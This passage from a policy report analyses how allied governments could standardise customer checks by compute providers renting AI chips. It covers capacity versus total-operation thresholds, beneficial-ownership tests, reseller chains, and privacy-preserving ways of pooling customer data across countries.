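A limit can apply to capacity, meaning the number of chips a customer holds at one time, or to total operations, meaning the computing done over a period. The November 2026 US rule uses a capacity limit, while the EU AI Act uses total operations, with a threshold of 10^25 for training a model.

The US limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 300 to 330 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score 36,000 to 40,000 TPP each, depending on the version. Nvidia sells many Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Four racks total 10.4 to 11.5 million TPP, so a customer could rent four and stay under the limit, but a fifth would exceed it.

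Converting capacity into operations takes two more numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a common precision for training. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 760 H100s would perform:

760 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

At that rate, the customer would need about 385 days to reach the EU's limit of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the limit of 10^26 in President Biden's revoked order. The table applies both limits to four rentals, using the same assumptions.

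| Rental | Capacity (TPP) | Total operations | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s for a year | 1.6 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 1,000 H100s for a week | 15.8 million | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 700 H100s for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 B200s for a year | 72 million | 5.7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

At $2.50 per chip-hour, the one-week customer pays $420,000 and exceeds the capacity limit, while the two-year customer pays about $31 million and stays within it. The choice of unit matters less for the largest rentals. For example, ByteDance's cluster in Norway, which Morales puts at over 2,000 B200s, has six times the capacity limit and could pass 10^25 operations in about nine weeks.

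A limit on total operations also needs a time period, because otherwise every long-term customer would eventually reach it. Even 100 H100s would pass 10^25 operations after eight years. The EU avoids this problem by counting operations for each model, but a compute provider does not know which operations belong to which model. If the period is a year, a customer needs about 800 H100s running continuously to reach 10^25, which already puts it over 12 million TPP. At these levels, the capacity limit covers nearly everyone the yearly limit would cover, as well as many short-term renters.

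The exceptions are customers with unusually efficient software and those that train at 8 bits. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16, so about 400 of them could perform 10^25 operations in a year. Their TPP stays the same, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. Governments that set a limit on operations should therefore state which bit length they assume.

Capacity is also easier to administer, because the provider knows it when signing the contract. Egan and Heim preferred total operations and proposed tracking them through the chip-hours on providers' bills. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the limit, and cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. A limit of 10^25 operations is about 7 million H100-hours. A customer with 700 H100s would trigger the 50% warning after about seven months and reach the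 limit after fourteen. But if the provider assumed that the chips ran at full speed, the customer would reach it in under six months. Allies could avoid disputes over this assumption by stating the limit in chip-hours for each type of chip.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote-access restrictions as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much compute companies accumulate and use over time. The November rule manages this only loosely, because its limit does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips.

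Both kinds of limit have to count chips across linked sites, as the US rule does. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters now need more power and cooling than one site can supply.

### Choosing the number

There is no scientifically correct limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only four give numbers. The capacity at which they would begin licensing or monitoring ranges from 16 H100s to 10^18 operations a second, which is about 1,000 H100s at 16 bits. The US limit of 760 H100s is near the top of that range. The range for total training operations is wider, from 10^22 to 10^25. Some of these proposals aim to stop dangerous AI development altogether, so they naturally set lower limits than a customer check would need.

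Part of the difficulty, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is that most risks increase gradually, but a threshold divides companies into those with duties and those without. Governments also have to compromise between what worries them and what they can measure. They can count chips quite precisely, but 800 H100s are not noticeably more dangerous than 750.

Any compute limit the countries choose will go out of date. As chips improve, more ordinary customers will pass a fixed limit. Five racks of Blackwell chips are already enough, and each new generation will require fewer racks. A government that wants to keep the number of checks steady has to raise the limit.

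Better training methods get more capable models out of the same compute, which is a reason to lower the limit. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, 10^25 operations in 2029 would produce a model that takes 8 × 10^25 today. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% is 10^24, which 760 H100s could supply in under six weeks. However, Egan and Heim point out that society may become better at coping with powerful models, which would be a reason to raise the limit.

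### Running models

Ansari points out that the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and the Biden order do not count the compute used to run finished models. Running models may account for most of the compute in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported figure of about four times as much compute for running models as for training them.

Running a model for longer can also improve its answers, for example by letting it make many attempts and choose the best. Ansari suggests that this might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, and the gain surely varies a lot by task. But it means that a customer with modest training compute and a lot of compute for running models could be more important than a training threshold implies.

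A capacity limit treats training and running models alike, which suits the November rule because BIS wants to restrict both for advanced models. With a limit on total operations, regulators have to decide whether to count both uses or only training. If they count both, a company that serves a chatbot from 2,000 H100s could pass 10^25 operations within a year without training anything. Counting only training would require the provider to distinguish it from other uses.

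Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this from billing records and basic technical data, without looking at the customer's code, but they acknowledge that the methods still need to work against customers who disguise their work. The task may also be getting harder because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which they run the model many times on a task and train it on the results. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this kind of training needs fewer updates between chips. Fast connections between chips, which Egan and Heim suggested as one sign of training, may therefore become a less reliable sign.

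The same paper proposes measuring a model's capabilities as a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and running compute. A regulator with the developer's full records could try this, but a compute provider could not, because the customer may have trained the model somewhere else. Capacity is the better measure for deciding whom to identify, while total training operations are more useful for deciding which developers a provider should report.

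### Who revises a shared limit

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, without a full new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of power because AI changes so quickly. It also recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to review the limits. In the United States, BIS can change its TPP limit by issuing another rule. It may do so fairly soon, since Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on both the limit and how BIS counts linked data centres.

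Allies that adopted the American figure would have to copy each change Washington made or let their rules diverge. If every change required unanimity, one government with a large cloud industry could block any reduction. A reasonable compromise would be for a technical panel to propose a limit each year, which would take effect after a few months unless several members objected. The panel could publish conversions for new chips more often, since these are more technical than political.

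Members could safely set lower limits for themselves, but a higher limit in one country would let customers avoid checks by buying compute there.

### Light checks for all, full checks for large users

The three purposes of customer identification call for such different limits that one number cannot serve them all. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that providers would do light checks on every customer and full checks on those above a high threshold. A version with three levels might look like this:

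| Who | Illustrative limit | What the provider does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer | None | Records a name, contact details and a working means of payment | Tracing criminals |
| Large users | 1.6 million TPP (about 100 H100s) | Also traces owners and the ultimate parent | Export control |
| Largest developers | 10^26 training operations in a year (about 8,000 H100s running all year) | Also reports to the government | Seeing who trains the most capable models |

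The threshold for full checks on large users is 100 H100s, deliberately well below the US limit of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). Chinese customers' chips probably count together towards that limit, so a data centre that traced ownership only above 760 H100s could exceed it with two unidentified Chinese customers renting 400 chips each. With full checks from 100 H100s, exceeding it would take at least eight unidentified Chinese customers. A customer with 100 H100s pays about $2.2 million a year and can presumably provide ownership documents.

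The main objection is to the light checks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that the 2024 proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value their privacy and a wide range of companies. Some earlier commenters doubted that identity checks would work at all, because cyber criminals know how to avoid them. BIS itself describes attackers who register temporarily and move quickly to new servers, and they may well use stolen identities. Light checks would also do little for export control, since they do not reveal a customer's parent company.

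Light checks help a provider notice that ten accounts with 90 chips each belong to one company. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid the higher levels by splitting their chips across accounts. The cost depends on what "light" means. According to BIS, commenters said that providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method already, so recording a little more would be cheap. Requiring a passport from every student who rents a server would be expensive and would add little for the other two purposes.

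Another objection is that customers will stay just below a published limit, as bank customers did with the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be close enough to the limit to try this, because most would use either very little compute or an enormous amount. That is plausible at the scale of the largest training runs but not at 100 or even 760 H100s. Contracts of that size are ordinary, and a company that wants 105 chips can probably manage with 95, just under a limit of 100.

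Some commenters wanted providers to decide which customers need closer checks, based on risk. This would make it harder for customers to avoid checks by ordering just under a fixed limit. But providers in eight countries using their own judgement would recreate the differences that a common standard is meant to remove. The standard could instead set fixed limits as a minimum and require providers to look more closely at customers below them when something seems wrong, such as when a new company with two employees orders 95 chips.

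Allies that cannot agree on light checks could adopt the two higher levels first, because export control and oversight of large models do not require providers to identify everyone with a single server. Providers could use their existing billing records to look for customers with several accounts.

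## Agreeing what providers must check about a customer

A common standard has to specify what providers ask of customers large enough to need full checks, and how far providers may trust the answers. Egan and Heim compiled the most detailed list in 2023, adapting it from banking. The table lists their items in the order a provider would work through them.

| Step | What the provider collects or does | Can it verify the answer? |
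|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Name, legal form, registered address, tax or registration number, articles of association, directors and senior managers | Yes, from official documents |
| Check a register | Confirms that the company exists and that its details match | Yes, where there is a usable register |
| Trace the owners | Each beneficial owner's name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number | Identity yes, but often not whether the list of owners is complete |
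| Screen against lists | Compares all these names with sanctions lists and the Entity List | Yes, apart from confusion between similar names |
| Ask the purpose | A general description of the work, and details of anyone who will sublet the compute | Mostly no |
| Monitor use | Chip-hours, type of cluster, changes to the contract | Amounts yes, purpose only roughly |
| Keep records | Documents and decisions, including refusals | The provider creates these itself |

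Egan and Heim expect companies to already have the identity and ownership details, because banks ask for the same information. The provider still has to notice when a customer with correct paperwork looks odd. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for chip exporters, most of which would also work for rentals. These include an address that turns out to be a law office, a website that differs between its English and other versions, and a refusal to say where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS also tells exporters to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. Many honest AI start-ups are that new, so this sign means little without others.

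A customer's stated purpose is the hardest item to verify. The provider can compare it with the order, since a company that says it will run a small chatbot does not need 2,000 chips with the fast links used for training. The 2024 US proposal would have gone further for large training runs, requiring providers to report the expected computation, the start and end dates, and the developer's security practices, including past breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). Providers would have had to take the customer's word for much of this. A common standard should label such answers as customer statements, so that regulators do not mistake them for verified facts. The answers are still worth collecting, because a government can penalise a customer for lying.

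Some of Egan and Heim's signs of a "high-risk" customer are too vague for a common standard. These include a board with "significant ties" to a country of concern, directors affiliated with its research institutions, and large flows of data to it. One provider might report a Canadian company because a director also teaches in Beijing, while another might see nothing unusual. These signs would work better as reasons to ask more questions than as automatic grounds for a report.

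Providers should keep records of refusals as well as approvals, since an investigator may want to know who tried to rent compute and failed. US export rules already require companies to keep records for five years, which seems a reasonable default.

### Three tests of ownership

Countries differ most over ownership. Current and recent rules use three tests: who the customer's beneficial owners are, what combined share listed companies own, and where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

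Under the beneficial-owner test, the provider looks for individual people. The US definition, which the 2024 proposal also used according to Mondaq, includes anyone with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%. British law sets the threshold at more than 25%, so a person with exactly a quarter of the shares counts only under the US definition. The test suits money-laundering cases, where investigators want to find the person who benefits. It is less suitable for export control because it can miss a group of smaller investors. Three Chinese investors with 24% each would own 72% of a company, but none would appear on the provider's form unless they also had substantial control.

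BIS adopted the combined-ownership test in September 2025 in its affiliates rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). If companies on the Entity List together own 50% or more of a foreign company, that company comes under the same restrictions as its owners. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% and another owns 15%, which adds up to exactly 50%. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

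BIS applies the 50% test again at each level of a chain. If a listed company owns half of company C, which owns half of company D, then D is restricted, although the listed company's indirect share is only 25%. If the listed company instead owned 49% of C, and C owned all of D, neither C nor D would be restricted, even though the indirect share of D would be 49%. Multiplying the percentages down the chain would rank the two cases the other way round, so a common standard has to specify which method providers should use.

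BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, BIS is back to its earlier approach of restricting a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless it lists them by name. The law firm Blank Rome says exporters dealing with an unlisted subsidiary should look for signs that it will pass goods to its listed parent.

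The affiliates rule concerns exports and transfers, so it would not by itself make every rental to such a subsidiary illegal. But allies could apply two of its features to compute. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake must resolve the question or get permission before going ahead. BIS also treats a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation.

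Checking names against a list would miss most of the companies the affiliates rule covers. Kharon, which sells ownership screening, found that a 50% test would cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of them on any government list. Most belonged to Russian and Chinese owners, but hundreds were in places such as the EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia. Allied governments also differ in how they add up ownership stakes. British sanctions guidance sets the threshold at more than 50% and normally does not combine separate owners' stakes unless the owners act together.

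The headquarters test in the November 2026 US rule applies whether or not a company is on a list. CM Trade Law, a blog by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, advises exporters that they need to analyse a customer's ultimate beneficial ownership to apply the test. A provider has to follow the chain of ownership to find out who is at the top, even though the test sounds simpler than adding up percentages.

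### A company with two Chinese shareholders

Quayside Imaging is a hypothetical company in Toronto that wants to rent 1,000 H100s. One Chinese company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. Its three Canadian founders own 15% each and run the business.

| Test | Does it catch Quayside? | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owners at 25% | It reveals a Chinese owner if one person owns all of either Chinese company | If both Chinese companies have many small shareholders, it may reveal only the founders who run Quayside |
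| 50% combined ownership by listed companies | Only if both Chinese companies are listed, which makes 55% | If only one is listed, its stake is just a warning sign |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Probably not, because neither Chinese company controls Quayside | If both belong to one Chinese group, that group is the ultimate parent |

The beneficial-owner test also differs from the other two because it tells the provider whose details to collect and does not restrict anyone. Under the British wording, the test would no longer cover the owner of the 25% shareholder.

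Quayside could therefore rent the chips without restriction under all three tests even if Chinese companies owned most of it. Whether that is a problem depends on what a government fears. Two passive investors that compete with each other may have no influence over what Quayside computes, but a shareholder with 30% and a board seat might be able to get its own work done on Quayside's chips.

Allies can decide what providers should record even if they disagree about which of these companies to refuse. The standard could require an ownership chart showing every shareholder with at least 10%, where each has its headquarters, who can appoint directors, and who is at the top of each ownership chain. Each government could then apply its own access rule to the same facts. For Quayside, the chart would show both Chinese shareholders and whether they belong to the same group.

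The 10% figure is a judgement, but it makes combined ownership much harder to hide. Three owners can together hold a majority while each staying below a 25% limit, but with a 10% limit it would take at least six. Listed companies could submit their public filings instead, since they may have thousands of shareholders and already have to disclose the large ones.

### Why ownership registers are uneven

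The provider also needs records to check the chart against. Company registers usually show that a company exists and who its directors are. Official information about owners is much less complete, and it became harder to obtain in both the EU and the United States after 2022.

An EU directive adopted in 2018 required member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company. The EU Court of Justice struck this requirement down in November 2022, in two cases about Luxembourg's register. The applicants argued that publishing owners' details exposed them to risks such as kidnapping. The court held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, closed their registers to the public within days.

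Under a 2024 directive, people now need a "legitimate interest" to see information in the registers, and member states had until July 2026 to apply this rule. Journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering can qualify. So can a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid links to money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks have separate access for customer checks. A compute provider that wants to know whether a customer has a Chinese parent does not clearly fit any of these categories. If the EU adopts a common standard for compute, the same law should give providers access to the registers.

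The United States has sharply reduced ownership reporting. When Egan and Heim wrote their paper, companies registered there were about to start telling the Treasury who controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, even those with foreign owners, and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. Compute providers could not have used this register directly, because the public could never search it, but investigators could have. If a Delaware company now gives a provider in Frankfurt a chart of its owners, there is no federal ownership record to support it. The United States is therefore one of the hardest countries in which to verify who owns a company, even though it presses its allies hardest to look into ownership.

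The United Kingdom has a free public register of people with significant control of companies and began to phase in compulsory identity checks for them in November 2025. Singapore has a central register of controllers, but only public authorities can consult it. CISA and its partner agencies recommend collecting the Legal Entity Identifier, an international company code. Its records can also help because they may name a company's direct and ultimate parents, although companies can decline to report a parent if they give a reason.

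Even an open register may only record what a company has reported about itself, and researchers posing as customers have obtained shell companies without proving who they were. The standard should therefore list the acceptable evidence for each country. Where no register is available, this might be a certified list of shareholders and audited accounts, in which international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and ultimate controlling party. Without agreed evidence requirements, each provider would decide how much proof to demand from a Delaware company, and customers would soon learn which providers demanded the least.

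### Checks along a chain of resellers

If the company with the direct contract checks the final user, companies further up the chain need some way to know that it did.

BIS's 2025 guidance relies mainly on written promises. It suggests that an exporter selling chips to a compute provider ask for a signed statement that the provider does not give companies headquartered in China or another listed country access to train AI models. The provider should also promise to pass the export rules on to its own customers. A dishonest reseller can easily sign such a promise, and an honest one may not know who its customers' customers are. BIS also recommends visiting data centres or using certified independent auditors to check providers' statements. A common standard could extend these audits to customer files, for example by having an auditor check a sample of a reseller's files every year.

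The owner of the chips would not learn from audits when separate customers together exceed the American limit. Suppose a data-centre owner in Norway leases 5,000 H100s to a cloud company, which resells 1,000 of them to a reseller in Poland. The reseller rents 400 to each of two companies with Chinese parents. Each contract covers only 6.3 million TPP, but together they cover 12.6 million, which is over the limit. The Norwegian owner may need a licence because the November rule covers indirect access, but the owner has no contract with the reseller or either customer.

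The Norwegian owner would need only a code for each customer, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, the number of chips and the dates of the rental. Every reseller would have to use the same code for the same customer, so that the owner could detect a customer splitting an order between resellers. The code could not be calculated directly from a public registration number, because a competitor could put every number in the register through the same formula and find the match. An independent body would have to issue the codes.

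The standard must also specify who is liable when a reseller gets a check wrong. If providers were liable for every mistake, they would demand all the final user's documents themselves, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. If they were never liable, they would have little reason to avoid careless resellers. A reasonable rule would protect a provider that had audited its reseller and seen no warning signs.

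### Relying on a check made in another country

A customer that has passed the full check in Canada should not have to start again in Japan. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force already lets countries allow a bank to rely on another regulated institution to identify a customer and its owners. The bank must obtain the main facts immediately, be able to get copies of the documents on request, and monitor the account itself. It remains responsible if the check was wrong.

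Suppose Quayside passes a Canadian provider's check in March and asks a Japanese provider for another 500 chips in September. The Japanese provider could accept the Canadian file if Canada applies the common standard, the check is less than a year old and Quayside confirms that its owners have not changed. The Canadian provider should also have examined the documents itself. If it had relied on a third provider, which had relied on a fourth, an error in the first check could pass from country to country without anyone examining the documents again.

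The Japanese provider would still have to screen Quayside and its owners against Japan's lists, and it might face a stricter access rule than the Canadian provider did. If so, the file would need to include Quayside's ownership chart, not just a record that it had passed, for the Japanese provider to apply Japan's test without repeating the research. This is another reason for the standard to specify what providers record as well as what they decide.

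The Canadian provider may be slow to hand over Quayside's file because it does not want to help a competitor win Quayside's next contract. The standard could give customers the right to have their file sent to another provider.

### Privacy and identity data

Under Egan and Heim's list, a company that rented from five providers would give all five its owners' personal details, and any of the five copies could leak. The list also covers key personnel, who may not own any of the company.

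There is also a political objection. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron in 2024 that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Many customers would worry more about the US government obtaining their owners' names than about an American cloud company knowing them. Whether the government could obtain them depends on the rules for transferring data abroad.

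European providers have a more immediate legal problem. EU data-protection law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or national law, so an American export rule does not count. A provider in Frankfurt that traces owners only to comply with the November rule needs another justification, usually that its own legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. A common standard written into EU law would give it a firmer basis. The court's 2022 ruling should not prevent this, because the court objected to access for the general public, and here only the provider and the authorities would see the data.

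The simplest improvement would be to keep less data about owners. Once a provider has verified an owner's identity, it could delete the home address and keep only the country of residence, since none of the ownership tests uses the rest of the address.

A specialist company could also do the check. The customer would send its documents to an accredited checker, which would give the provider only the ownership chart and the result of the list screening. There would be one copy of the documents instead of five, and a customer would not have to show its owners' passports to a company that may compete with it. However, the checker would be an attractive target for hackers. If customers chose and paid the checker, it would have a reason to be lenient, so regulators would need to inspect its work. The provider would still have to act on what it saw, as BIS warns exporters that they may not "self-blind"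 to avoid needing a licence.

Reusable credentials would give customers more control over their data. A checker, bank or government agency would verify the documents once and issue a digitally signed statement, which the customer would store and present to each provider. The provider would check the signature and confirm that the issuer had not withdrawn the statement. Some designs let the customer reveal one fact at a time, such as an owner's country of residence without the date of birth. Around the end of 2026, EU member states are due to offer digital identity wallets that can do this. The main weakness is that ownership can change after a credential is issued. If the Chinese company with 30% of Quayside bought out the founders, the old credential would remain valid until someone told the issuer. Ownership credentials should expire after a few months, and customers should have to report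 any change of control within days.

For the largest training runs, Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments and that cloud companies only confirm they have done so. A French developer could then describe its model to the French authorities without giving the same details to its American provider, though the provider would still have to know who the developer was.

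These designs do little for people who object to identifying themselves at all, such as a dissident who rents a small server to publish a website. Their objection is a serious argument against light checks on every customer, but a much weaker one against full checks, because a company large enough to need those has already told its bank who owns it.

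## Exchanging customer information between countries

Allied countries can agree on the same limits, ownership tests and evidence and still miss a large customer, because each provider sees only its own contract. Suppose Marram Systems, a hypothetical Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, rents 600 H100s from each of five unrelated providers in Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia. Each rental is about 9.5 million TPP. Each provider does the full check, finds the Chinese parent, sees that the rental is under the US limit of 12 million TPP, and signs the contract. Marram now has 3,000 H100s, or about 47 million TPP, roughly four times the limit.

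If the five providers have no other Chinese customers, none of them has made a mistake. A limit on total operations would leave the same gap. Each provider's 600 chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but all 3,000 chips together would pass that threshold in just over three months.

Telling the five providers about each other would not be enough under the current US rule, which adds up chips in different data centres only if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster notes that digital links can count, so BIS might argue that a customer running one training job across all five sites had linked them. But the definition seems aimed at sites that their operators have connected. To act on shared information, the allies would need an access rule that adds up each customer's chips across all providers.

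### How useful scattered chips are

Marram's 3,000 chips are nearly as useful for running finished models as 3,000 chips in one building. Training one large model is harder because the chips ordinarily pool their corrections to the model after every step, and a slow link would leave them idle most of the time.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this traffic. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps. The sites then send each other only the overall change in their copies, average the changes and start again from the result. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites successful training runs for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication.

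*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives a small example of how exchanging less data affects model quality. Standard training of a language model on two machines moved about 200,000 gigabytes between them. DiLoCo, exchanging changes every 128 steps, cut this to 94 gigabytes, and the paper's own variant cut it to 6.7. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 34.1 to about 35.4 with either method. On four machines, DiLoCo did slightly better than standard training, so differences this small may not mean much.

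A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the team used this method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and on standard benchmarks it matched a model trained in a single data centre. At two bytes per parameter, sending one copy of the model over such a link takes about 40 to 90 seconds, which is too slow to do after every training step but tolerable once every several hundred steps. The sites can also use different generations of chips, as five unrelated providers probably would.

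These models are small by current standards, and one company controlled all four regions. I expect Marram would lose some efficiency on a large training run but keep most of the value of its chips.

Heim and colleagues were less worried about split purchases in early 2024. They pointed out that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the limit were set just above today's largest training runs, a developer of the next generation would have to divide its work among more than ten providers, and few providers are big enough. This argument supports a limit of 10^26 operations but not one of 760 H100s, which Marram can avoid with only five contracts.

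### Reports to governments

Banks report suspicious transactions to a national agency called a financial intelligence unit. The Egmont Group connects these agencies to share intelligence, and Egan and Heim (2023) put its membership at 166. One unit can request information from another or volunteer it. The receiving unit may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on.

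Compute providers could likewise report to their own governments, which would share the reports with each other. But financial intelligence units mostly exchange information about people they already suspect, and Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could protect privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Nobody, including its five providers, has a reason to suspect Marram. Catching split purchases would require providers to report every customer above a fixed size and governments to compare the reports routinely, perhaps every month.

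Heim and colleagues also propose that US providers report an allied country's customers to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. If every member did this, one government could add up all of a customer's rentals. For example, a Canadian company's five providers would all report to Canada. The proposal works less well for Marram. Reports on Marram would go to Singapore, but its Chinese parent could rent through five subsidiaries in five countries, and each report would then go to a different government. Sending the reports to the ultimate parent's home country would not help, because that is China. The allies would have to choose one member to receive all reports on customers with parents outside the group.

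### A joint register of large customers

The allies could instead set up one body to keep a register of large customers. Each entry would need only a customer code, the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, the provider, the number of chips and the dates. A provider would enter each new contract before it started, and the body would tell the provider if the customer's total, including its parent's other subsidiaries, was over the limit.

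The Bank of Italy runs a similar register for loans. Lenders report what each borrower owes them, and the central bank tells each lender how much each of its customers owes in total without naming the other lenders.

A register would be the fastest of the three arrangements. It would flag Marram at the second contract, when Marram's total reached 1,200 H100s, before the other three providers had delivered anything. But the body running the register would know every large customer in the group, which would make it an obvious target for spies. The members would also have to agree on a host country, whose courts and security services might be able to demand the whole register. A provider could also misuse the register to look up companies that were not its customers, so each query should require the customer's signed consent.

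### Matching encrypted customer lists

Egan and Heim suggest that providers could use private set intersection, a technique for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. In one common version, each side scrambles the entries with its own secret number, and the result is the same whichever side goes first.

Suppose a Canadian provider serves Quayside and Marram, and a Japanese provider serves Marram and Larkfield. Both providers use the same public formula to turn customer codes into numbers, which gives 7 for Quayside, 4 for Marram and 10 for Larkfield. The Canadian provider chooses 3 as its secret number, and the Japanese provider chooses 5. Each provider scrambles a number by raising it to the power of its secret number, dividing the result by 23 and keeping the remainder.

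1. The Canadian provider scrambles its own list. For Quayside, 7³ is 343, which leaves 21. For Marram, 4³ is 64, which leaves 18. It sends 21 and 18 to Japan.
2. The Japanese provider scrambles these with its own secret number and returns the results, 14 and 3, in the same order.
3. The Japanese provider scrambles its own list, which gives 12 for Marram and 19 for Larkfield. It sends both to Canada in random order.
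4. The Canadian provider scrambles these with its secret number and gets 3 and 5.
5. The Canadian provider compares 14 and 3 with 3 and 5. The number 3 is in both lists, and it was second in the list that came back from Japan, so the shared customer is Marram.

The Canadian provider never learns that Larkfield is a customer in Japan, and the Japanese provider never learns about Quayside, but each learns how many entries the other has. With a number as small as 23, anyone could work out the secrets by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent.

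The match shows that the two providers share a customer but not how much it rents. Many honest companies use several providers, so a match alone means little. Providers can find a customer's total without revealing their own figures. For example, if five providers each rent it 600 chips, the first adds a secret random number, say 8,417, to its 600 and passes 9,017 to the second. Each of the others adds its own 600 and passes on the result. The last returns 11,417 to the first, which subtracts 8,417 and gets 3,000. This protects the figures only if the providers don't collude, since the second and fourth could together work out the third's.

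A provider can also cheat by listing companies it does not serve, to find out whether a rival serves them. An independent body could prevent this by signing each genuine customer's code, and other providers would reject unsigned entries. If Marram rented through five subsidiaries, the lists would match only if providers entered the parent company's code. Comparing lists in pairs also becomes cumbersome as more providers join, since five providers make 10 pairs but fifty make 1,225. Versions of the method that compare more than two lists at once exist but are more complicated.

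| Arrangement | What providers learn | What governments learn | What a central body learns | When it finds Marram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to governments | Nothing about other providers' customers | Their own providers' large customers, plus whatever other governments share | There is no central body | At the next exchange of reports |
| Joint register | Whether their own customer is over the limit | Customers over the limit, or more if members allow searches | Every large customer, its providers and its number of chips | At the second contract |
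| Encrypted matching between providers | Which customers they share and, with the extra step, the total | Only the cases that providers pass on | No customer names, if it only signs codes | At the next round of matching |

I think the best arrangement combines the first and third. Providers would report large customers to their own governments, and the governments would compare encrypted lists. Each government would see all the large rentals in its own country but would learn about rentals abroad only for customers on its own list. Providers would learn nothing about their rivals. This would be slower than a register, but a monthly comparison would still find a year-long rental early enough to stop most of it.

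### Sending personal data out of the EU

EU data-protection law protects people, not companies. Marram's name, its company code and the number of chips it rents are normally not personal data, but the names of its owners are. A German provider or authority needs a legal basis to send those names abroad. The easiest is a European Commission adequacy decision, which only some of the allies have.

The EU's arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States has been unstable. Heim and colleagues write that the EU Court of Justice overturned the first two versions, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not protect EU citizens' privacy well enough. The Commission approved a third version, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. Latombe appealed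 to the Court of Justice in October, so negotiators should check the status of that appeal before they rely on the framework.

Even a secure framework would not cover all the transfers that a common standard might need. It applies to American companies that join it, not to US government agencies, so a German provider could not use it to send owners' names to the Commerce Department. A 2016 agreement between the EU and the United States covers personal data exchanged in criminal investigations, but it does not clearly cover routine reports about lawful customers.

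The simplest solution is to leave the owners' names out. Governments can add up Marram's chips using only its code, its parent's code and the number of chips it rents. If the total is over the limit, one government can ask another for the ownership file under existing procedures for individual cases.

### US powers over American companies

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must comply with valid US orders for data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Heim and colleagues explain that Congress passed the act after the government struggled to get data that US providers kept in foreign data centres. They also report that in 2022 the government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

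US officials can use these powers to get customer files only with the right kind of legal order. But if an American company's data centre in Frankfurt serves Marram, US authorities may be able to get Marram's customer file whatever the allies agree about exchanging information. A joint register on an American company's servers would carry the same risk, unless the register's operator encrypted the entries and kept the keys itself.

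European governments could reasonably ask the United States to promise not to use these powers to get around the limits in an exchange agreement. A US president could make that promise, but a later one could withdraw it.

### Sharing customer details between rivals

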